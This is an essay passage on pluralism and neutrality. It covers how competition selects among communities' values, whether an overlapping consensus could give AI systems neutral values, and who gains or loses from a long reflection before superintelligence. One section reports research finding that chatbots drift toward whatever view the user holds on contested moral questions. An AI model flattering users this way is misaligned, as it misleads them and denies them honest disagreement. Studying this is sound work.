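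In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their mental work to standard modules because these are more efficient, until nothing conscious is left. In another, those who only work outcompete those who spend time on play, music and humour. Either way, an advanced civilisation might contain nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom argues that under some conditions the only remedy would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, which could change what it takes to succeed.

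In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. One is a race that everyone would rather avoid, such as an arms race. Since all the competitors would gain by stopping, they can in principle agree to stop. Wolff's communities may be partly in this position, since they grow alike though possibly nobody wants them to.

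The other problem is that some values may themselves help people win. Carlsmith starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", roughly that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources and then use the resources differently. The assumption fails against rivals like the Locusts, who want the race itself and so have no reason to agree to stop. It also fails when the winning method involves cruelty or deceit, or leaves no time to reflect.

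How badly copying fails depends on what a person values. The maximiser can copy almost anything, since she too wants resources and can put off creating flourishing lives until later. The suffering-reducer can't copy a method that makes workers miserable, because she wants to prevent that misery. The believer can't break God's law for a few centuries and then go back to obeying it. A treaty to limit births would face the same difficulty as a treaty with the Locusts, though the reason is more benign. According to Bostrom, Hutterites see large families as a divine blessing, and they would gain nothing they care about by having fewer children.

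Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of pure competition would be worthless. The winners would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Cooperation might survive because it is useful. But he thinks such a world could be very bad, and that the best futures probably require limits on competition, even though whoever sets the limits might become a tyrant or end all growth and discovery.

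Calling the outcome bad is a value judgment. Carlsmith's examples of goodness include pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, and a person who admires strength above all might welcome a world without most of them. But people who refuse to limit competition also put other people's values at risk, and they can't justify doing so just by saying that they left everyone alone.

### What would weaken selection

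Fixed territories keep large families from crowding their neighbours, and they would also slow Wolff's buyers if communities refused to sell to outsiders. A community could adopt such a rule by owning its land collectively. But fixed territories favour whoever owns land at the start, and they don't help with matters that a whole country must decide together, such as who has to serve in the military. In the report that Tercatin describes, Haredim make up 23.5 percent of Israelis eligible for military service, and the institute expects that share to reach 40 percent by 2050.

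Coordination could help the town that shares its income. If every town charged a minimum tax, high earners couldn't avoid it by moving. But low-tax towns hope to attract those high earners, so they would refuse to agree to one. A common authority would then have to compel them, and an authority that sets taxes for redistribution goes beyond Nozick's minimal state.

Parents pass on their values imperfectly, so a community also gains an advantage if it keeps a larger share of its children than its neighbours do. If every community, or every upload, could pass on its values without loss, this advantage would disappear, and values would no longer drift towards the ones that are easiest to pass on. Some communities or uploads could still produce more children or copies than others. Perfect copying would also preserve errors, including any as bad as Aristotle's defence of slavery.

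Selection may also have no single winner, since success can depend on the environment. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. The Amish seem to have found an environment that suits them. They want to live in the countryside, where Anderson says other populations are barely growing or slightly declining. Elizabethtown College counted 43 new Amish settlements in the past year and none that dissolved, and it lists fertile farmland at reasonable prices among the reasons for founding them. Wolff expected communities with other values to lose their land to richer buyers, but the Amish have kept finding more, at least so far.

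### Are fair terms enough?

A defender of the framework can reply that unequal growth isn't unfair. Patten's cricketers were few, but that was nobody's fault, and they had the same access to the field as the softball players. Nozick's theory of property supports this reply, because under it even very unequal holdings are just if people acquired them justly and then traded without force or fraud. If communities began on fair terms, none has a complaint when it shrinks.

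An obvious objection is that they never began on fair terms. After Singer summarised Nozick's theory, a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that the actual history of property involves force and fraud. The objection matters a great deal for existing countries, but less for settlers on an empty planet.

But even those settlers would have to choose their terms, and more than one set looks fair. Low-tax towns gain if people who leave may take their share of the property, while groups like the Hutterites gain if it stays with the community. Both rules apply to everyone alike, but the choice between them partly decides which communities will still exist in two hundred years.

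The reply also removes much of the framework's appeal, since Nozick offered it as a home for many utopias. If Wolff is right, a socialist born in the first generation has a fair chance to found a town, but by the fifth generation a socialist with the same legal rights has no socialist town to move to. Even if nobody has wronged her, she lacks what the framework seemed to promise.

An authority could protect ways of life that are in decline. The philosopher Charles Taylor defended one such policy in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). Quebec generally required French-speaking and immigrant parents to send their children to French-language schools. Taylor explains that the aim was to ensure there would be French speakers in future generations, not just to help those already alive. He accepts that this isn't neutral, since Quebec treats the survival of its culture as a good. He thinks a liberal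 society may pursue such a goal if it protects everyone's basic rights and respects those who don't share the goal.

Kymlicka wants to justify protection without ranking cultures. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), he imagines two shipwrecked groups, one much larger than the other, whose members bid individually for an island's resources. Members of the smaller group end up scattered among the larger and would have to spend much of what they have to live together, while the majority can do so without spending extra. They are at a disadvantage because they are few, not because they chose badly. Kymlicka thinks people need a secure culture to choose how to live, so the smaller group may claim protection as a matter of fairness. This answers Wolff's worry about land quite well, at least for peoples with their own language and institutions.

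Taylor objects that Kymlicka's argument covers only living people who need their culture, and doesn't justify keeping it going indefinitely. Kymlicka also distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a given time. By this distinction, Quebec's culture survived the 1960s, even though the Catholic Church lost much of its hold there. The believer would say that what she cared about had died. Kymlicka's protection is for people who want to be free to revise their way of life, but she wants hers to stay as God commanded.

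Protecting a declining way of life also costs money. Wolff notes that people who hope to live in rugged self-sufficiency can find life impossible when they are taxed for services they don't want. A tax to preserve one declining way of life could therefore end another. An authority that refuses to protect any of them avoids that particular injustice, but then purchasing power and family size determine which ones survive. The last Shakers, who are celibate, might object to that basis for deciding.

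## Can an overlapping consensus give AI systems neutral values?

The founders of a framework have to choose rules about property, taxes and schools, and every choice helps some communities outlast others. They could still look for rules that all the communities accept, each for its own reasons. Rawls developed this idea for democratic states. AI researchers have since borrowed it, because the same chatbot may talk to both the believer and the maximiser, and its developers have to decide which values to give it.

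### Agreement for different reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life. A government could make them share one doctrine only by oppressing them, so no such doctrine can be the public basis of a constitution. Rawls applies this to liberal philosophies as well as to Catholicism and Marxism. Kant based his defense of free institutions on an ideal of autonomy, and Mill based his on individuality, but many citizens of democracies share neither ideal. Rawls looks instead for a political conception of justice, a set of moral principles that covers only a society's main institutions and draws on ideas familiar in its democratic culture.

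A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because people should govern themselves, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. They have an overlapping consensus, even if each thinks the others' reasons are mistaken.

Such a consensus can survive a shift in power, unlike a truce based on interest. Suppose two churches each have half the population, and one then grows to 80 percent. If they kept the peace only because neither could win a war, the larger church loses its reason to keep it. If both believe that forcing people to worship is wrong, the larger church still has a reason to keep the peace. Rawls therefore wants a consensus that is "moral both in its object and grounds", though he admits that this is often impossible until people's beliefs change.

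### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls needs only reasonable people to agree. According to the encyclopedia entry *Public Reason*, he defines them by two commitments. They propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do the same. They also accept the "burdens of judgment", his name for the reasons sensible people disagree about morality and religion. Evidence is complicated, concepts are vague, and people's experience affects how they weigh values. Someone who accepts this won't ask the state to enforce a doctrine that others can sensibly doubt.

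In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) also requires a reasonable doctrine to accept constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. He writes that political liberalism "does not engage" people who see politics as "a relentless struggle to win the world for the whole truth".

Many religious people can pass. In a 1998 letter to his editor, Rawls wrote that religions based on the authority of a church and a sacred text can support a constitutional democracy, though he made an exception for fundamentalism. The believer probably fails now, because she denies that respecting her neighbours can mean leaving them in error. She would pass if she came to think that God wants obedience only if it is freely given and that an honest neighbour might fail to see the truth.

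The suffering-reducer passes easily, but Rawls leaves out the animals she cares about, much as Larmore's equal respect did. Rawls counts someone as a full member of society if they have the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so a future AI system that felt nothing could qualify even though a suffering pig could not.

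### Ten groups

Which principles count as agreed depends on the test for including groups. Suppose there are ten groups, and a principle counts as agreed if every group that passes the test accepts it. One group consists of conquerors, who accept no principles. The other nine reject killing and robbery. Three of the nine (a theocratic movement, a revolutionary party and the believer's community) would punish people who abandon the true doctrine, and the other six would not. Five of those six want an equal vote for every adult, while the sixth, a group of peaceful traditionalists, wants the learned to govern. Four of the five want a guaranteed minimum income, and the fifth is libertarian.

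| Test for joining the agreement | Groups that pass | Agreed principles |
|---|---:|---|
| No test | 10 | None |
| Keeps the peace if others do | 9 | No killing or robbery |
| Also gives up force in matters of belief | 6 | The same, plus freedom to change one's beliefs |
| Also accepts free and equal citizenship | 5 | The same, plus equal votes |
| Also accepts that every citizen needs adequate means | 4 | The same, plus a minimum income |

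Tightening the test can only add principles to the consensus, because it leaves fewer groups to object. A philosopher who wants a particular principle can therefore get it by excluding whoever rejects it. Rawls's requirements are near the bottom of the table, since every political conception he admits gives citizens basic rights and adequate means to use them. Nozick's followers would probably fail the last test.

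Each principle in the table also does little more than restate the test. If "reasonable" means accepting free and equal citizenship, we should expect reasonable people to agree on equal votes. But the five groups that accept equal citizenship might also agree to ban torture, one because God forbids it and another because it produces false confessions. The test doesn't mention torture, so we would learn something from their agreement.

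### Is the agreement rigged?

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that calling some people unreasonable disguises a political decision. Those with the power to decide who counts as unreasonable present their decision as something reason requires. Jung (2021), in *Respecting Pluralism*, builds on her criticism, arguing that people can't contest a dominant group's power if nobody acknowledges it, and that this feeds hostility to the establishment. The traditionalists in the example have some grounds for this complaint. They threaten nobody and would let everyone believe what they like, yet they lose their say once the test includes equal citizenship.

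The philosopher David Estlund has a more logical worry, which *Public Reason* illustrates with a man called Albert. Suppose moral principles are valid only if Albert endorses them, and Albert endorses this rule. The rule then passes its own test. So does the rule that political principles are valid only if all reasonable people can accept them, provided that reasonable people accept that rule. Albert's endorsement obviously gives him no authority, so passing its own test doesn't show that a rule is correct. A defender of the second rule has to explain why the agreement of reasonable people matters when Albert's doesn't. Estlund thinks the defender must say that the rule is true, but Rawls had hoped to avoid resting his theory on disputed claims about moral truth.

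Jonathan Quong, one of Rawls's main defenders, accepts that liberal ideas are built in. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues that political liberals ask whether people who already accept freedom and equality, but will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, can justify laws to one another. They were never trying to persuade people who reject freedom and equality. "Unreasonable" is then a technical term, and calling someone unreasonable doesn't by itself take away any of her rights.

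This seems right about what Rawls was doing, and it answers the charge of circularity. But it limits what an overlapping consensus can offer to people who want a process open to everyone. The resulting principles have neutrality of justification only among those who pass the test. The believer may still vote and attend her church, but nobody owes her a justification she could accept.

### From states to AI systems

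The philosopher Iason Gabriel, then at the AI company DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that even if researchers discovered the true moral theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else by argument, and that imposing it by building it into a powerful technology could become a form of domination. He therefore looks for principles that people with different outlooks would each regard as fair.

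Rawls could rely on the shared political culture of a democracy, but AI developers with users all over the world can't. Gabriel therefore suggests human rights, which thinkers in the African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended. He finds a trade-off much like the one in the table. Negative rights, such as protection from violence, have wide support but rule out only certain actions, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give an AI system more guidance but have much less support.

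Published codes of AI ethics are another possible source of consensus. Gabriel cites a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found that 84 documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But people who endorse "fairness" may disagree about whether it covers only how a system treats people or also who gains from it. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were little represented in them. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus "may be premature".

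He also considers democratic votes and principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. The believer would object to the second method because it asks her to choose as if she might not have her faith.

Later proposals often try to leave more of the choice to users and communities. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions respond to what people value without imposing one vision of flourishing. It would give AI systems a structured account of values, which "places constraints on what can count as a value", to separate values from addictions, passing fads and the results of outside pressure. This distinction is sensible when someone can't stop scrolling on her phone, but it is harder to apply when a young woman obeys her elders, because a believer calls this devotion and a critic might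 call it outside pressure.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) goes further, discussing how communities with different ideas of the good life could themselves author the models that serve them. One existing design, Modular Pluralism, connects a general model to small models that each represent a particular community, culture or outlook. Developers can add another small model without retraining the general one. This design is rather like an archipelago in software and has some of the same problems. Somebody has to decide which communities get a model, and children may have to use the one their parents chose.

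In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) doubts that any design could settle such matters. A system's developers, its users and the people it affects want different things, so he thinks institutions must keep deciding whether it is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists several things a model might represent, including average opinion, expert judgment and the interests of the most vulnerable. It also warns of an "alignment-induced consensus". If hundreds of millions of people get their answers from a few models, developers could help create the agreement they claim to have found.

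### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could reflect many outlooks. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to leave the religion she grew up in. In the population the developers have in mind, 70 percent would say no, 20 percent would say yes, and 10 percent would say it depends on the religion.

A model with Overton pluralism would set out the whole range of reasonable answers. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that are politically acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism would answer from whatever outlook someone had selected, so it would say yes if the believer's elders had chosen the setting. A model with distributional pluralism would give each answer about as often as the population does. In 1,000 conversations, it would say no about 700 times, yes about 200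 times, and "it depends" about 100 times.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) favours the first kind because training a model to give a single answer may privilege some perspectives and exclude others. But the developers then need their own reasonableness filter. For example, they have to decide whether the range includes the view that people who leave a religion belong in prison. Even if they include the believer's answer, she may object that the model treats God's command as one opinion among three.

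Distributional pluralism avoids judging which answers are reasonable, but each user gets one answer more or less by chance, and communities with large families gain influence as they grow. The developers also have to choose which population the model's answers should match. Steerable pluralism suits the believer best, provided she or her elders control the setting, but it suits her daughter much less if the daughter secretly asks the same question and gets the elders' answer.

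Models may not deliver any of these in practice. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement. Such a model could look balanced across all its users because it tells both believers and atheists that they are right, yet no user would meet any disagreement. In their small test, with 198 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 on GPT-4o, both models moved towards the user's view on contested moral questions, and these changes of position scored poorly on whether they were based on good reasons. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to change their position only for principled reasons, but acknowledge that people will disagree about what counts as principled.

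### Asking the public

Some researchers have asked people directly which rules they would accept, instead of working out what reasonable people would accept. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed hateful, irrelevant and duplicate statements, then kept those that had broad support in both of the main clusters of opinion. About half of the ideas in the resulting rules matched those in the rules Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on tests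 of language and mathematics.

This is probably as close as anyone has come to building an overlapping consensus for a model, but three filters shaped the result. Only Americans took part, the researchers decided which statements were unacceptable, and divisive proposals dropped out. Those proposals included a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The surviving rules therefore don't settle this old political dispute, and the model will have to take some position on it whenever a user's question depends on it.

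*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which OpenAI supported through its Democratic Inputs to AI program, started from divisive questions instead. A sample of 500 Americans explained what they thought a chatbot should attend to in three cases, including one about abortion, and then judged which of the resulting values were wiser. About 89 percent thought the outcome was fair, even if other participants hadn't ranked their value wisest. That is impressive for a subject like abortion. However, the method assumes that people find out what is wise by reflecting and comparing, which the believer would accept only for questions that God has left open.

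### What developers ask for and what tests find

In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view and describe significant views fairly. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or a civil servant and asks it not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic also wants Claude to emphasise the strands that favour cooperation and terms that many people can accept. This emphasis is close to the first of Rawls's two commitments, so it favours traditions that already have such strands.

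It is harder to measure whether models are even-handed than to ask them to be. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay supporting the Republicans'. One of Anthropic's own models judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. The share of even-handed pairs ranged from 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4 to 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's two models scored 94 and 95 percent. Anthropic's grading of its own models deserves some suspicion, though two competitors scored higher. Even a perfect score would show only that a model is neutral between two American parties, and the believer might think both parties are wrong about nearly everything that matters.

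Tests across countries use a wider range of outlooks. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), by Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues, compared the answers of five OpenAI models with surveys from 107 countries and territories. By default, the models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's in 71 to 81 percent of cases. Models released since then may differ. The result suggests that users can steer a model away from its default, but users who don't know it has a default won't try to change it.

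A more recent experiment raises doubts about whether models hold positions consistent enough to be called neutral or biased. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine leading models three dilemmas. In one, a system monitoring an industrial plant detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene, although its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review. The researchers wrote each dilemma in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, sometimes added information that made one option clearly better, and ran 10,500 trials per model. No model behaved consistently across all three dilemmas. In the worst case, rewording alone shifted the rate at which a model chose an action by 99 percentage points.

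That figure is a maximum, and the models had to make a yes-or-no choice under time pressure in invented situations. Still, if a model's verdict depends that heavily on wording, developers can't assume that it will apply agreed principles as people intended. Libert and colleagues propose that a model must at least be consistent before anyone can align it with any set of values. They say their only moral assumption is that a model shouldn't reject an option that everyone with a stake prefers and every relevant authority explicitly permits. The believer could reject even this assumption unless God counts as an authority, because she thinks that what he forbids is wrong even when everyone wants it.

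## Does pausing for reflection favour some moral views?

If people can't agree on principles for AI systems now, they could agree to think for longer before anyone does something irreversible. The believer and the maximiser might both accept a long reflection, because neither has to concede anything at the start. But waiting is much harder for some people than for others, and a person who is already sure of the truth may see no reason to reconsider it.

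### What stops and what continues

Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, quotes at length from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. In Ord's plan, humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction and similar disasters is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards tries to achieve its full potential. Ord wants people to be reasonably sure of the broad shape of their aims before they take any step that could settle much of the future. His examples of such steps include genetic improvements to human biology and the freedom to adopt very different bodies.

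Ord expects life and progress in most areas to continue during the reflection. He compares it to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects took centuries. He guesses that it would be worth reflecting for centuries or more before making major irreversible changes, and for longer still before settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. The ten thousand years and the million years are MacAskill's figures. MacAskill later added that people should be fairly free to move between societies, because migration is some evidence of which societies are better. He doesn't count a high birth rate or fast economic growth as evidence of that, and he suggests that international norms might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Both points matter to the believer, whose community grows by having large families.

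Ord hopes the reflection will end with a final answer about which future is best. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. In one of the interviews MichaelA collected, he says he would doubt that a correct view exists if they failed to converge. He has also considered dividing the universe among individuals. If ten billion people shared ten trillion galaxies, each would get a thousand and could then trade with the others. He thinks this would turn out pretty well, but that many people might miss the correct view if they each went their own way.

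Newer versions of the long reflection use AI to shorten it. In the blog post *For A Deep Reflection*, a researcher at Forethought reports that Ord never meant his proposal to be exact, and agrees that nobody could halt progress for a thousand years so that people could reflect. But once AI can do intellectual work cheaply, a few years of "deep reflection" might achieve more than people could in those thousand years. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had considered a planet-sized computer that could perform 10⁴² computations every second, a million times the roughly 10³⁶ mental computations performed by all the humans who ever lived. Stocker replied that people would still have to build the computer, and might make irreversible mistakes before it was finished.

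A shorter reflection means less delay but makes the outcome depend more on whoever sets it up. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it. He wants them to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people make the judgments and hand that role to AIs only gradually, if at all. People can do that over ten thousand years, but if the whole reflection takes three years, they may have little choice but to trust the AIs' summary.

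### Who loses by waiting?

The maximiser seems to lose most from a delay. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated the loss. If our local supercluster of galaxies contains ten trillion stars and each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. The argument applies to any view on which the value of lives adds up, future lives count fully, and those lives are worth living, including views that value friendship, character and beauty as well as pleasure.

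Bostrom nevertheless concluded that someone with such a view should care far more about safety than speed. He reckoned that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A simple model shows where a figure like this can come from. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, *T* the number of years the settlement would last, and *r* the increase in *p* that people gain by waiting *D* years. If every year of settlement is equally valuable, waiting is worthwhile when

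(*p* + *r*)(*T* − *D*) > *pT*, or *D* < *rT*/(*p* + *r*).

If *T* is one billion years, *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.01, the longest worthwhile delay is about 11 million years. She would lose only 0.001 percent of such a future to MacAskill's delay of ten thousand years.

So the maximiser loses little by waiting, as long as waiting is safe. If the world had even a one-in-a-million chance of destroying itself each year, ten thousand years of reflection would reduce the expected value by about 1 percent, a thousand times more than the delay itself would. A 5 percent chance that the pause never ends would reduce it by 5 percent. She should therefore ask how secure the pause is and who can end it, and hardly worry about its length.

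People alive today have much more reason to worry about the length of the pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 more years on average, and that a successful superintelligence could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 more years. If the alternative is never launching it, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is roughly 40. This simple model ignores the option of waiting for better safety, and most people would refuse a gamble on those odds. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once the technology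 is ready, because researchers can probably make the fastest progress on safety when they have the actual system to study.

He acknowledges that the best date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, but they may not agree about the risks. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in the present circumstances, although he is 58 and so has less time to wait than most. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

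Delay would also harm farm animals. In *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, Ord (2020) writes that the injustices done to billions of animals in the meat industry must end. Ending factory farming before the reflection would mean acting on a disputed moral view that the reflection was supposed to settle. But if people waited for an agreed answer, the animals would go on suffering until the debate ended. MacAskill suggests that humanity might fix some of today's worst problems along the way, but he mentions poverty, which is easier to agree about.

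Suppose releasing a superintelligence today carries a 10 percent risk of killing all people and animals, and a century of work would reduce this risk to 5 percent. If the release goes well, the superintelligence ends ageing at once and factory farming within ten years, and civilisation flourishes for a billion years. Until the release, ageing and factory farming continue as they are now.

| Who comes first | Unit | Act now | Pause for a century |
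|---|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone who will ever live | Expected years of flourishing civilisation, in millions | 900 | 950 |
| People alive today | Expected years of life left to each | 1,260 | About 40 |
| Farm animals | Expected years of factory farming still to come (fewer is better) | 9 | About 110 |

Pausing is better on the first view and worse on the other two. Adding up the columns can't settle the matter, even after reversing the sign of the last row, because the answer depends on the units. Measured in millions of years, the first view's gain from pausing is only 50, and the loss of 1,220 years for each living person outweighs it. Measured in single years, the same gain is 50 million and outweighs everything else. To pick the right unit, someone would have to say how many years of future civilisation make up for one year of a living person's life, and that is what the first two views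 disagree about. (Some philosophers have proposed methods for weighing rival moral theories, but these need their own assumptions.)

The conflict depends on how long the pause is and what it covers. If two years of work were enough to halve the risk, about 1.5 percent of people would die in the meantime at present rates, and the average person alive today could expect to live about 1,310 years instead of 1,260. A pause on settling space, with medical research continuing, would harm living people even less. But a cure for ageing would change human biology, perhaps irreversibly, and Stocker thinks a long reflection would have to consider any drastic extension of human life. If the cure had to wait until the reflection ended, everyone alive today would die before receiving it.

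### Who loses by reflecting?

The believer doesn't mind waiting to settle the stars, since her people aren't ready to leave anyway, but she worries about the debate. She already knows how God wants people to live, so she thinks ten thousand years of argument can't improve on that knowledge and may well lead her descendants astray. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that they will be argued out of their faith, she sees the reflection as a 30 percent risk of catastrophe with no possible gain.

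Many religious people would be more hopeful. Someone who thinks God gave us reason so that we could find him might expect honest inquiry to lead to him. Others treat studying and arguing about sacred texts as a form of worship. They could gladly join in the reflection, though they might expect it to explain the revealed law rather than replace it.

Secular people can be in the believer's position too. Suppose a woman has studied ethics for years, thinks there are several defensible views and no fact about which is correct, and has built her life around one of them. If she reopened the question, she might lose her commitment, and she thinks there is no truth to find. MacAskill lists things he considers good on basically any moral view, such as greater intelligence, knowledge and empathy, and more time. The woman may want all of these to pursue her aim better, but not to reconsider it.

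*For A Deep Reflection* replies that if more reflection wouldn't improve our decisions, then less probably would, since it would be a strange coincidence if we already did exactly the right amount. Yet few people want their leaders to think less before making enormous decisions. This argument works well against someone who accepts the usual methods of inquiry but doubts that more reflection would help. But the believer can accept that we should reflect less, because she thinks people have already spent too much time on whether to obey God when they should have been thinking about how to obey him.

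### Who sets the procedure?

Everyone who reflects has to start somewhere, and the starting point can affect the result. *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of someone who plans to learn a lot of facts before doing ethics. She might begin with world history, Western philosophy or Eastern philosophy, and whatever she reads first will affect how she understands the rest. Even with a perfect memory, she might reach different conclusions depending on the order.

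Carlsmith examines a related problem with the theory that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. To have full information, that version would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines meeting his idealised self and learning that it wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which it can only compare to abstract jazz. He would prefer happy puppies, and he can't tell whether his idealised self has seen something precious he can't grasp or has gone wrong.

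Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist may consider it brainwashing before she reads it, but afterwards she will think she has learned something. She could use her present values to decide whether ideal reflection includes the novel, and they would rule it out. She could instead use her idealised values, but she can't know what those are until she has chosen a procedure for reflection. A third option is that some procedure is the right one whatever she thinks of it. Carlsmith finds problems with all three options and concludes that she has to decide how much authority to give each possible version of herself.

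One such decision is when to stop reconsidering. People with a conservative reflection strategy protect some of their convictions from the start, while those with an open-minded strategy first try to learn as much as they can. Most people would fall somewhere in between. The believer is conservative about God's law and may be open-minded about how to apply it to spaceships. MacAskill wants to keep as much as possible open, including the method of reflection, which makes the long reflection very open-minded. But it can't stay that way, because people who never form convictions never reach an answer. If no moral truth determines when the people reflecting are ready, they will have to choose when to stop, and that choice may affect what they conclude.

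The long reflection takes place in a safe world that may already have dealt with its worst problems. Many people who devote their lives to preventing suffering are moved by horror at suffering that is happening now. People who grow up in safety and comfort may never feel that horror, and suffering-reducers could lose the debate for that reason alone. But horror may also distort judgment, and people may think better when they are comfortable.

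MacAskill's answer is to structure collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. A critic of his essay on viatopia replied that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. For example, the believer's community treats a quotation from scripture as decisive, but people in a philosophy seminar would barely count it as an argument. The organisers could let participants vote on which arguments are good, or appoint experts, but the believer would expect to lose under either method unless her people were the majority or chose the experts. The critic thinks humanity would first need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Such a breakthrough would require much of the agreement that the reflection was supposed to produce.

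A defender can point out that scientists also began without agreed methods and improved them over time. This is encouraging for the empirical parts of moral questions, such as whether fish feel pain. But moral philosophers can't test their methods the way astronomers could, by checking predictions against the observed positions of the planets. A procedure for reflection may therefore become more refined without getting closer to a standard that its critics accept.

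### Could anyone enforce it?

Stocker doubts that humanity could begin such a reflection. Removing the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with all the weapons, and either could be the kind of irreversible choice that people were supposed to reflect on first. *Long reflection*, an entry in an online forum's encyclopedia, notes that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict so often that it may make no sense to treat them as separate stages.

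Even if the pause began, somebody might break it. Stocker argues that a group that expects others to break the pause has more reason to break it first. Suppose a thousand groups can launch ships, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in any century. The chance that nobody launches is about 37 percent over one century and less than 0.01 percent over ten. The pause would therefore need strong enforcement to last even a thousand years, and Stocker expects the enforcers to be authoritarian. He also asks why 500 generations should sacrifice their own interests for people further from them than we are from the builders of the Pyramids.

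Hanson thinks the proposal requires even more power than its defenders realise. Most irreversible changes come from many small choices rather than a few dramatic decisions. Within decades, these choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo, as happened when cities grew up around the car. A government that wanted to prevent all such changes for centuries would have to intrude on ordinary life far more than one that merely controlled nuclear weapons. People would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong the pause forever.

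Ord's own version avoids much of this. He wants only the minimum of binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody, and he would let most change continue. His defenders add that people could forbid only changes that are irreversible in principle and allow those that are merely hard to undo. Hanson has replied that, apart from total extinction, perhaps nothing is irreversible if we are willing to devote enough resources to undoing it. He is right that there is no sharp line, but officials could still recognise some clear cases. For example, recalling a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would be much harder than building railways in a country that regrets its motorways.

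Other critics worry that people would reason less well during a pause. War and trade punish those who misunderstand the world, and engineering rewards careful reasoning. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shun anyone who doubts them. If the economy also stopped growing, people could improve their position only at someone else's expense, and they would use moral arguments to do so. Migration is only weak evidence of which societies are better. A town where nobody has children may attract many migrants from towns that do, and so look better than the places it depends on. A limit on national populations could also force the most popular countries to turn people away, so migration would no longer show where people want to live.

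These critics would rather reflect while humanity grows and settles the stars. That answers the worry about stagnation, but reflection takes time, and settlers who stopped to reflect would fall behind in Hanson's race. People who had never listened to the philosophers at home might own most of the galaxy before those philosophers reached a conclusion.

### Is refusing to pause more neutral?

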